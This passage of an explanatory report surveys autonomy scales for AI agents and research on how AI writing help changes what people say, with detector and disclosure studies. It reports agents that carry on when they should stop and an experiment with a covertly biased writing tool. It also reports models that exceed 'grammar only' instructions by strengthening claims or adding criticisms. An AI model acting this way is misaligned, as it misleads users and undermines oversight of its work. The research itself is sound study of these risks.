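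The Defense Science Board's other main objection was that levels direct attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. Military planners had treated the levels as steps in a development programme, with more automation as the goal. The board said this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft, and the aircraft's autonomy level would not show how many people were needed.

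The board proposed recording which tasks the person and the computer perform at each phase of a mission and at each rank of command, along with the trade-offs. Such a record is more informative than a number but takes more work. With three phases, three ranks of command and the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, it would have 36 entries.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) supported the board and argued that "autonomy" combines two ideas. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more alone than their engineers allowed, because a mistake would have been so costly. A machine with the opposite combination is more dangerous, because it is free to do things it cannot do well.

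The ten levels are ambiguous because they combine self-sufficiency and self-directedness in one scale. Johnson and colleagues considered a machine at about level 6 that finds the options, selects one and carries it out, but only at a person's request and with their approval. The machine is fully self-sufficient, because it can do all the work, but it has no self-directedness, so the term "semi-autonomous" describes neither property.

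Autonomy also depends on the task. As Bradshaw and colleagues noted, a thermostat does its small job without supervision, but a household model would not work outdoors in Antarctica. Some of the cars in a 2007 race for driverless vehicles could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only partly autonomous at finishing the race. A company can therefore try to raise or lower its product's autonomy level by redefining the task.

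Bradshaw and colleagues also argued that autonomy levels treat different kinds of work as interchangeable and simultaneous activities as sequential. They criticised the assumption that a machine simply replaces the person who used to do a job. Someone who gives a household task to a robot still has to set its goals, monitor it and correct it, which requires different skills from doing the task.

### Why a coarse scale can still be useful

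Wendling defended the driving levels as a convention. The committee could have drawn them differently, but they are comprehensive and consistent, and people could not argue about them without the shared vocabulary. The boundary at level 3 also has practical consequences. Wendling warned that a company could face serious liability if it told drivers they could stop watching the road when its system was only at level 2.

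This defence answers much of the criticism. The Defense Science Board objected to using levels as a plan for building better machines, whereas the driving levels specify what the person in the seat must do. SAE International also accepts that a vehicle has no permanent level, so it assigns the level to the feature in use. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves insisted that only people are held responsible for consequences, so it makes sense for a scale to identify what a person has to do.

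The defence works best where the duty already exists. Traffic law required someone to watch the road long before cars could steer themselves, so the scale only had to define who that was. A company that wants similar levels for office software first has to decide what someone must check, and when. The answer may differ for a draft email, a payment and a change to a customer's record, even if the software does all three with the same autonomy.

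### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The most detailed scale for AI agents also focuses on the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
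| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | Makes the plans and approves any action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback, requests changes and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it meets an obstacle | Approves or refuses certain actions, and supplies passwords |
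| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in how the agent asks for input. Before writing a research report, for example, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. Confirming is quicker, but it is also easier to do without thinking, a risk that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open how an agent should recognise which actions are important enough to need approval.

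They separate autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs. A developer can make an excellent agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one work alone on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it performs thousands of calculations in the background.

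Feng and colleagues propose putting the level on an autonomy certificate, a digital document that records the maximum level at which an agent can operate. A developer would submit the agent, with evidence that it never exceeds that level, to an outside body such as a government agency or a nonprofit, which would then run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of AI model, instructions, tools and environment, so a developer who changed any of these, for example by adding a tool that edits databases, would need a new certificate.

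The certificates could help someone build a system from several agents. If every agent is at level 1, they will all wait for instructions. If every agent is at level 5, they may communicate so little that nobody can easily correct the system. But a higher level does not always mean more risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

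A weakness of their proposed test is that it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is largely a matter of capability. An assessor first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and classes it as level 5 if it does well enough. Otherwise, the assessor repeats the tasks with more and more help until the agent passes, and assigns a level based on the amount of help. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent, and an agent scores 60 per cent alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice. The test places it at level 3. Yet the agent might have carried on alone through all the tasks it failed, and it would do the same for a customer who left it unattended. A certificate of maximum autonomy therefore also requires a test of whether the agent stops when it should.

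### What level 3 means on other scales

Other researchers disagree about whether autonomy is separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises with general capability. A 2025 scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapts the driving levels and starts with a system that performs a single automated task. According to the compendium, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

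*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses a scale of six levels, on which an agent reaches level 3 when it can decide to return control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this scale to agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on their own. It placed them at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. The same agents would be at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues if their owners stepped in only to remove obstacles. Their lower level on Mirsky's scale would be a poor reason to supervise them less, since an agent that cannot recognise its limits needs more supervision than one that can.

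*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) ranks agents that work with databases and other data, and bases its levels on the driving scale. At its level 3, the agent takes charge and the person supervises, whereas at level 3 of the driving scale the person no longer has to supervise.

| Scale | The person's part at level 3 |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Chooses from a few options |
| SAE International | Need not watch, but takes over when asked |
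| Mirsky | Takes over when the agent returns control |
| *A Survey of Data Agents* | Supervises the agent's work |
| Feng and colleagues | Gives advice and feedback |

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels for medical agents, and no current system fully reaches level 3. A hospital buying a "level 3" agent would need to know which scale the seller had used. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a commentary on military robots, attributes the Defense Science Board's earlier rejection of levels to this kind of disagreement between scales.

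### One coding session

A hypothetical coding session shows how the level of autonomy can change while the agent stays the same. At 10:00, a programmer starts fixing a bug that charges some customers twice. For 20 minutes, an AI agent suggests lines of code and the programmer accepts or rejects each one. The programmer then asks for a plan. The agent proposes five steps and revises them when the programmer requests another test, and the programmer approves the plan at 10:30. While the programmer attends a meeting, the agent spends an hour changing 14 files and running tests. Its settings require it to stop if it needs a password or is about to delete data, but neither happens.

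| Time | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:20 | 1, operator | The programmer plans the work and decides on every suggestion |
| 10:20 to 10:30 | 3, consultant | The agent makes the plan and revises it on request |
| 10:30 to 11:30 | 4, approver | The agent works alone but would stop for a password or a deletion |

The plan is the hardest part to classify. It would be at level 2 if the programmer had edited it directly and taken on some of the steps. Approving the plan does not make the programmer a level 4 "approver", because an agent at that level displays its plan without waiting for comments.

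The activity log for the last hour would look the same if the agent were at level 5, since the agent met no obstacle that required it to stop. Because the two levels differ in what the agent would do at such an obstacle, an assessor would have to examine the settings or give the agent a task that requires a deletion to tell them apart.

Averaging the levels by time gives (20 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 60 × 4) ÷ 90, or about 3.2, but no part of the session was at that level. Averaging also assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4, and a ranking gives no reason to think so.

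Under the proposal by Feng and colleagues, the certificate should list the agent at level 4, the highest level available with these tools and settings. That number suits a company deciding whether the agent may ever work unattended. It is less useful for deciding how to supervise a programmer who only uses suggestions, since that programmer's agent would have the same certificate. A better certificate would include the maximum level, the modes below it and what makes the agent stop in each. The company could then disable unattended work and treat the agent as level 3.

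Suppose the programmer had connected the agent to the live payments database at 11:00. The new tool would invalidate the certificate an hour into the session, and someone would have to notice. A new test might still place the agent at level 4, because it would stop for the same reasons as before. But a mistake could now charge real customers, while half an hour earlier it could only have spoiled files the programmer had yet to review. A rule that based its safeguards on the level alone would require the same oversight before and after the connection.

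Conceptual work can settle whether one number can measure everything people want it to, because a single clear counterexample is enough to show that it can't. This agent was at three autonomy levels in 90 minutes with the same model, so the level cannot also measure capability. The agent would have stayed at level 4 as the possible damage grew, so the level cannot measure danger either. A level can still represent one duty, as it does in the driving scale, if everyone agrees what the duty is and when it applies.

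Researchers need records of how people supervise agents at work, because definitions cannot establish how people use these systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accepted a fellow researcher's point that existing models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. After the meeting, one programmer using a level 4 agent might read every changed line in the 14 files, while another using an agent at the same level might accept all the changes unread.

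## Experiments: whether help with wording changes what people say

Rules that exempt grammar correction and polishing assume that help with language doesn't change the content. Researchers have tested this assumption in two ways. Some gave people a tool that suggests text as they type, and compared their writing and opinions with those of people who wrote without it. Others had a language model correct or polish finished texts, then looked for changes in meaning.

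### A writing tool that took sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had a tool that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, as some email programs do. The tool used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, with hidden instructions to argue that social media was good when helping 508 of the participants and bad when helping the other 491.

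Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media was good and 38 per cent that it was bad. People with the favourable tool were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it was good, and people with the critical tool were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it was bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds (the share of such sentences divided by the share of all others). If so, the favourable tool raised the share of favourable sentences from 28 to about 44 per cent, rather than doubling it.

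The writers' own opinions also moved, though less. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The average shift with either tool was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only about six minutes.

The tool affected the fastest writers most, so some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But it also affected the writing of people who spent four to six minutes on their posts. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the tool. Few noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the tool, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. People who think a tool is balanced are unlikely to declare that it influenced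 their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong, and 86 per cent of the full sentences the tool suggested supported its assigned side. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. The experiment therefore shows what a biased tool can do to a short opinion piece, but not how much an ordinary tool changes a scientific paper or a witness statement.

### Warnings that did not help

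Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

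Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of tool users who accepted none of the suggestions. These people were not a random group, because they chose to ignore the tool. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none started further from the tool's view, and the comparison understates the effect. A writer who accepted no suggestions could truthfully declare that AI wrote none of the text, and the narrowest reading of the English proposal on witness statements would not cover this kind of influence.

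In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could measure how far each person's opinion moved. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it right after, but neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

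A general notice that a program may be biased is therefore a weak safeguard. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better, but these experiments did not test that. They also did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use of the same tool.

### Tools without a deliberate bias

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and an email requesting leave. They randomly gave 65 of the 118 a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool suggested up to ten words at a time and was not instructed to favour any view.

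The tool made Indian and American writing more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same topic was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it. A program that predicted the writer's country from the leave email was right 82.9 per cent of the time without the tool and 60 per cent with it. Indian writers moved towards American writing more than American writers moved towards Indian writing.

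Grammar correction does not seem to explain this. Errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among Indian writers was too small to rule out chance. Some of the content also differed. One Indian participant without the tool described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another with the tool wrote about lights, sweets and family gatherings. Because these were different people, the example illustrates the pattern but cannot show what the tool removed from anyone's account.

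The study had only 118 participants, and its statistical test treated 6,960 pairs of their essays as independent, so the true difference is less certain than the test result suggests. The tool also did more than most exemptions for language help allow, since its suggestions made up about half of the Indian participants' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'.

How people use a chatbot may matter more than whether they have one. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than among people who had no chatbot. The other 28, who used it lightly (for example, for information or advice) or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the people without one. But participants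 chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

### Models told only to edit

Most exemptions concern text that a person has already written. To test such help, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three AI models, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

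In one essay, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A Claude Haiku model given the grammar instruction reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the word "perhaps".

However, the experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct only the grammar had conflicting instructions. The result does not isolate the effect of grammar correction alone. But the comments do not seem to explain all of the changes. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the emotional tone of the essays shifted even further when the models made general or minimal edits without the comments.

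Polishing can also add new content. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that models often added points to a review if they could see the submitted paper or were not told to preserve the review's content. In one example, a reviewer had written that some results "look good" and asked how the authors had trained their system. The polished version recommended rejection and requested more experiments, neither of which appears in the extract of the original review printed in the study.

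### What happens to "maybe"

Scientific and medical writers use words such as "may" and "suggests" to show how strong their evidence is. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models preserved the level of certainty when they paraphrased single sentences. It used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and measured how often the certainty went up or down.

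Depending on the model, certainty changed in 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences and in 24 to 38 per cent of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for a feature on a chest scan, but the paraphrase presented the disease as the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat it too soon.

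These rates count a slight change the same as a clear one, and another AI model did the scoring. To check the scoring, 129 people compared the certainty of 240 pairs of texts. The model agreed with their average view more closely than a typical participant did, but the participants often disagreed with each other, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A declaration that AI "did not change the certainty" of a text would therefore be hard to apply consistently.

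People also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that people inflate about 30 per cent of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. But an author who asks for a paraphrase expects the claim to stay the same, whereas journalists expect to reinterpret a paper for their readers. Published research shows signs of a similar change. Hedging words became 22.8 per cent less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, according to *SciZoom* (2026), although other changes in the field could also explain this.

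The wording of a request can encourage overstatement. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test that asked two models to make cautious scientific paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions strengthened the claims, for example by removing hedges or adding words such as "significantly". The test used invented paragraphs, and its designers were evaluating their own system for preventing such changes. The word "compelling" also invites stronger claims. Still, an author who made this request might sincerely describe it as polishing.

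In *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), a study of students writing in a second language, some models made the writing sound more certain by removing hedges, while others made it sound less certain by adding them. An editor therefore cannot correct for AI polishing just by assuming that every claim is too strong.

### Studies that found little change in meaning

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three models rewrite 300 personal stories under three different instructions, which produced 2,700 versions. The style changed consistently. Under the basic instruction to improve the story, all three models used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, and a wider vocabulary. But the meaning seemed to survive. On a scale where 1 is identical, the average similarity between a story and its rewritten version was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. *The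 Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also reports high similarity across several collections of texts, models and instructions.

These results don't rule out frequent changes in certainty, because a similarity score for a whole text mostly reflects its subject and main events. The stories averaged 244 words, so deleting one "not" would change 0.4 per cent of the words and might barely affect the score. The rewritten stories also had fewer words that express causes, such as "because", and more abstract language. Readers of a personal story may not mind that, but a court might if the missing words explained why a witness was looking the other way.

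The evidence partly supports the assumption behind the exemptions. AI polishing usually preserves what a text is about, but it often changes how strongly the writer makes a claim and sometimes changes the claim itself. Such changes matter far more in an expert report than in a thank-you letter. The two studies with high similarity scores did not test scientific claims or court evidence, where a single word can be decisive.

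### Narrower instructions and repeated edits

Careful instructions reduce these changes but do not reliably prevent them.

| Study | Narrower request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen | Preserve the author's voice and emotional tone | Changes in style were 32 per cent smaller but went in the same direction |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Make minimal edits | Pronouns fell by 31 to 56 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for general edits |
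| Belem and colleagues | Instructions meant to preserve certainty | Fewer changes in certainty, but not none |
| *Paper Pilot* | Strict rules for revising the paragraph | Models still removed hedges, 29 times in one case and 11 in the other |
| Saha and colleagues | Preserve the content, without seeing the paper | Models added new points less often |

In van Nuenen's study, asking a model to preserve the author's voice did more to stop it adding flourishes than to stop it removing features such as contractions. Additions are also easier for an author to notice, because they are on the page. To find a missing "perhaps", the author has to remember it or compare the two versions.

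Repeated edits can make the problem worse. When Belem and colleagues had a Claude 4.5 model paraphrase medical sentences, the model had made 20 per cent of them more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. The motorist's statement also became firmer step by step. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a broader test, in which 19 models edited documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, so a user might check several good edits and then miss a disastrous one. These tasks went well beyond polishing, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't apply to grammar correction.

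All the models in these experiments, including those from early 2026, have newer successors that may preserve meaning better. If a rule relies on such an improvement, someone would need to repeat the tests on the tools people use.

### Telling polished text from generated text

A rule that permits polishing but forbids generated text is hard to enforce unless someone can tell polished text from generated text. Saha and colleagues tested this on 50,156 peer reviews. They started with 3,499 that people had written for conferences between 2013 and 2017, then had AI models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows how often two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled a review as AI-written in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

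| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person without AI | 0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By AI, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By AI, from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors are good at finding reviews that AI wrote, but they mislabel about 3 per cent of polished reviews. Saha and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed that the models had added no technical content, so the reviewers would have followed a rule that allowed polishing. Pangram's error rate ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 per cent depending on which model did the polishing, and GPTZero's ranged from 1.3 to 9.2 per cent.

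How serious this is depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, of which AI polished 3,000 and generated 1,000. At the rates in the table, Pangram would flag 970 generated reviews and 93 polished ones, so about 9 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If AI had generated only 100 reviews, Pangram would flag 97 of them and the same 93 polished ones, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

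Both detectors can also label a text as mixed, but they apply that label differently. Pangram labelled 74.7 per cent of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5 per cent as human and most of the others as mixed. A conference that banned all AI help and punished anyone whose text was labelled mixed would therefore catch few polishers with Pangram and most of them with GPTZero.

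Grammar checkers seem to cause fewer false accusations. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 reviews, Pangram labelled 89 as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI. They concluded that such edits carry no risk of false accusations from Pangram. But zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, close to the rate for polished reviews.

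Other studies have found similar problems with detectors. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi showed that detectors often mistook lightly polished human writing for AI text, though the models and detectors they used are now old. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional human editing of academic manuscripts also changed detectors' scores, so hiring a copy editor may make an author look more or less like a user of AI.

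Changes made by polishing are easier to see when the original is available. Two members of Saha and colleagues' team separately compared 50 polished reviews with the originals and judged whether the AI had added new technical information. They agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. ICLR requires reviewers to keep the assessment they wrote before using AI, which makes this kind of comparison possible. It should work better for finding added criticisms than for finding changes in certainty, because participants in Belem and colleagues' study agreed much less often about changes in certainty, even when they could see both texts.

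## Surveys and text measurement: what people do and what they declare

Few journals see what a manuscript looked like before AI edited it, so most rely on authors to declare the help. To check whether they do, researchers compare how many people report using AI when asked, how many texts contain signs of it, and how many authors declare it. In medical research all three have risen since 2023, but declared use is far below the other two. The gap does not show how many authors broke a rule, because many journals exempt some help with language, and researchers cannot tell from the usual signs whether AI polished a paragraph or drafted it.

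### Words that became too common

Chatbots use some words, such as "delves" and "potential", more often than most researchers do. A single use doesn't prove that an author had help from AI, but a sudden rise across thousands of papers suggests that many authors did. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used such rises to estimate how many biomedical abstracts AI had written or edited. They found 379 words that had become unusually common by 2024. These words suit any research topic, so a popular new topic would not explain the rise.

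Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to almost 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, an American archive of open-access research. The word "these" shows how the calculation works:

1. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained "these".
2. A straight line through the monthly figures for 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT came into wide use, predicts 33 per cent.
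3. The difference is 17 percentage points, so AI helped with at least 17 abstracts in every 100.
4. That count misses AI-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Only 67 in 100 could gain the word, and 17 did, so the share with AI help is at least 17/67, or 25 per cent.

Even 25 per cent is a minimum, because AI does not put "these" into everything it edits. If *q* is the observed share of abstracts with the word, *h* the share expected without AI, and *a* the share among AI-edited abstracts, the proportion of abstracts with AI help is (*q* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*). Step 4 sets *a* to 100 per cent, its highest possible value. If *a* were 75 per cent, the estimate would be 17/42, or about 40 per cent.

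Nobody can observe *a* directly, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained any word from a large set. Almost every AI-edited paper should contain at least one of these words, so *a* should be close to 100 per cent and the minimum close to the true value. The set cannot be too large, though, or nearly every paper written without AI would also contain one.

| Biomedical papers published in | AI help with the abstract | AI help somewhere in the main text |
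|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

The earlier study's figure for 2024 abstracts was only 14 per cent because its method stopped at step 3. The newer figures include any amount of help, so a paper in which a chatbot edited a few sentences counts the same as one it wrote entirely.

AI help also varies within papers. In extracts of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so losing a "may" there can matter more than losing one from a description of laboratory equipment.

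The weakest part of the method is its straight-line forecast of human word frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but they gave the simulation the human word frequencies, so the test did not cover the forecast. An error in the forecast can change the estimate greatly when most papers would contain at least one of the words even without AI. In one version of the 2025 calculation, 95 per cent of papers contained at least one, and the estimate of 68 per cent implies that about 84 per cent would have done so without AI. If that baseline were actually 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to 50 per cent.

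Human vocabulary may well have changed. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are entering spontaneous speech. Someone who picks them up from colleagues will look like a chatbot user in these statistics. Other authors deliberately avoid the best-known words, which lowers the apparent use of chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues think both changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, but they do not know which of the two changes is stronger.

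### Comparing papers with a mixture

Another method starts with samples of human and AI writing, then estimates the proportions of each in a collection of papers by finding those that best explain how often different words appear. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* to study 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024.

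To simplify, suppose the estimate uses only one word, "intricate", which appears in 10 per cent of human abstracts, 40 per cent of AI abstracts and 16 per cent of this year's abstracts. The estimated AI share is then (16 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 20 per cent. But the 40 per cent comes from text that the researchers generated themselves. If a different prompt or model had produced the word in only 25 per cent of abstracts, the estimated AI share for the same papers would be 40 per cent.

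This problem also affects real estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35 and 18 per cent. They list Liang and colleagues' later estimates for September 2024 as 23 per cent of computer science abstracts and 9 per cent of abstracts in the Nature portfolio of journals. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest.

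The estimates for 2025 depend heavily on the field and method. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) puts the share at 26.9 per cent, up from 15.3 per cent a year earlier. Siler (2026) got 57 per cent by comparing how densely papers from four publishers used the marker words before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues consider 57 per cent too low, because the method assumes that human and AI writing never use the words at the same rate. A paper cited in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) objects more broadly, in its title, that lexical change "is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence".

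Comparisons between countries need particular care. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85 per cent of South Korean papers in 2025 had AI help, compared with 28 per cent of British ones. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to use a chatbot, so much of the difference is probably real. But Kobak and colleagues warned that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing a chatbot's unnatural words, so a British author could use AI as often as a Korean one and leave fewer traces.

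### What people report when asked

Surveys can cover the tasks people use AI for as well as the words it produces. In 2023, about a fifth of researchers in several surveys said they had used AI to write or edit text. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used it for writing assistance. Holzwarth and colleagues, who collected these results, take the later figure as support for their own estimates, though the surveys differed in their respondents and questions.

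Surveys often combine uses of AI that journals treat differently into a single answer option. In one survey from late 2023 and early 2024, half of 816 researchers said they used AI to "fix grammar or rephrase". Some journals exempt grammar fixes but require authors to declare rephrasing, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how many people had anything to declare.

A survey of 5,229 researchers that *Nature* published in May 2025 separated the tasks better. According to Holzwarth and colleagues' list, 28 per cent had used AI to edit a paper, 8 per cent to write a first draft and 8 per cent to translate a paper. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* reports that most respondents accepted AI for editing or translation but were divided over drafting, and that many were unsure which uses they needed to disclose. Library Learning Space (2025) noted that those who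 had used AI to prepare manuscripts often said they had not disclosed it.

Researchers therefore distinguish editing from drafting and judge them differently. That supports having separate rules for each, but it doesn't show that two researchers would put the same rewritten paragraph in the same category.

Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025) reported that 20 per cent of expert witnesses had used AI in that role, up from 9.31 per cent the year before. Its question did not define AI, so the figure depends on both how many experts use AI and what they think the term means. One psychologist listed Google Scholar, dictation software, meeting transcription and a platform for scoring tests. Another expert said that AI is now automatic in computer programs, "from spell checking to calendars in the background". By that definition, many of the 419 who said no must have used it too.

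The experts' comments also show how they sort their own uses:

- One types bullet points while interviewing parents and has AI turn them into sentences, but does "not use AI for any analysis".
- One uses ChatGPT to improve the writing and is confident that it "does not change my view or opinion".
- One listed paraphrasing technical passages alongside "administrative work" and searching documents.
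- One uses ChatGPT as a "debating board" for challenging their own opinions, and never for creating content.

The expert who uses AI as a debating board would have little to declare under a rule about drafting, because AI wrote none of the report. But this expert is the only one of the four who describes using AI to test the opinion itself, and that could well be covered by the Civil Justice Council's October test of whether AI influenced the evidence. The expert who uses AI to turn notes into sentences would probably declare nothing under a rule about analysis, though the rewriting could make a parent's hesitant remark sound firm.

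Bond Solon found that 89 per cent of the experts it surveyed wanted specific guidance. The respondents were not a random sample, and 71 per cent worked in medicine or healthcare, so their comments are better evidence of how experts think about AI than of how common each use is.

### What authors declare

Two large medical publishers require everyone who submits a paper to answer a question about AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined 25,114 papers submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors declared AI use in 1,431, or 5.7 per cent. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use for 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from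 1.6 per cent in September 2023 to 4.2 per cent in May 2025. A later reply to a reader's letter, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, gives a rate of up to 6 per cent.

Most of these authors declared fairly mild uses. At the BMJ Group, 87 per cent of those who declared AI had used it to improve their writing. At JAMA Network, half of the reasons given for using AI concerned language and editing, and 8.2 per cent concerned generating or drafting content. Those drafting uses amount to about 0.2 per cent of all submissions, whereas 8 per cent of the researchers in *Nature*'s survey said they had used AI for a first draft.

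Declarations are similarly rare in published papers. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5 per cent), and *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles in an ophthalmology journal (4.4 per cent).

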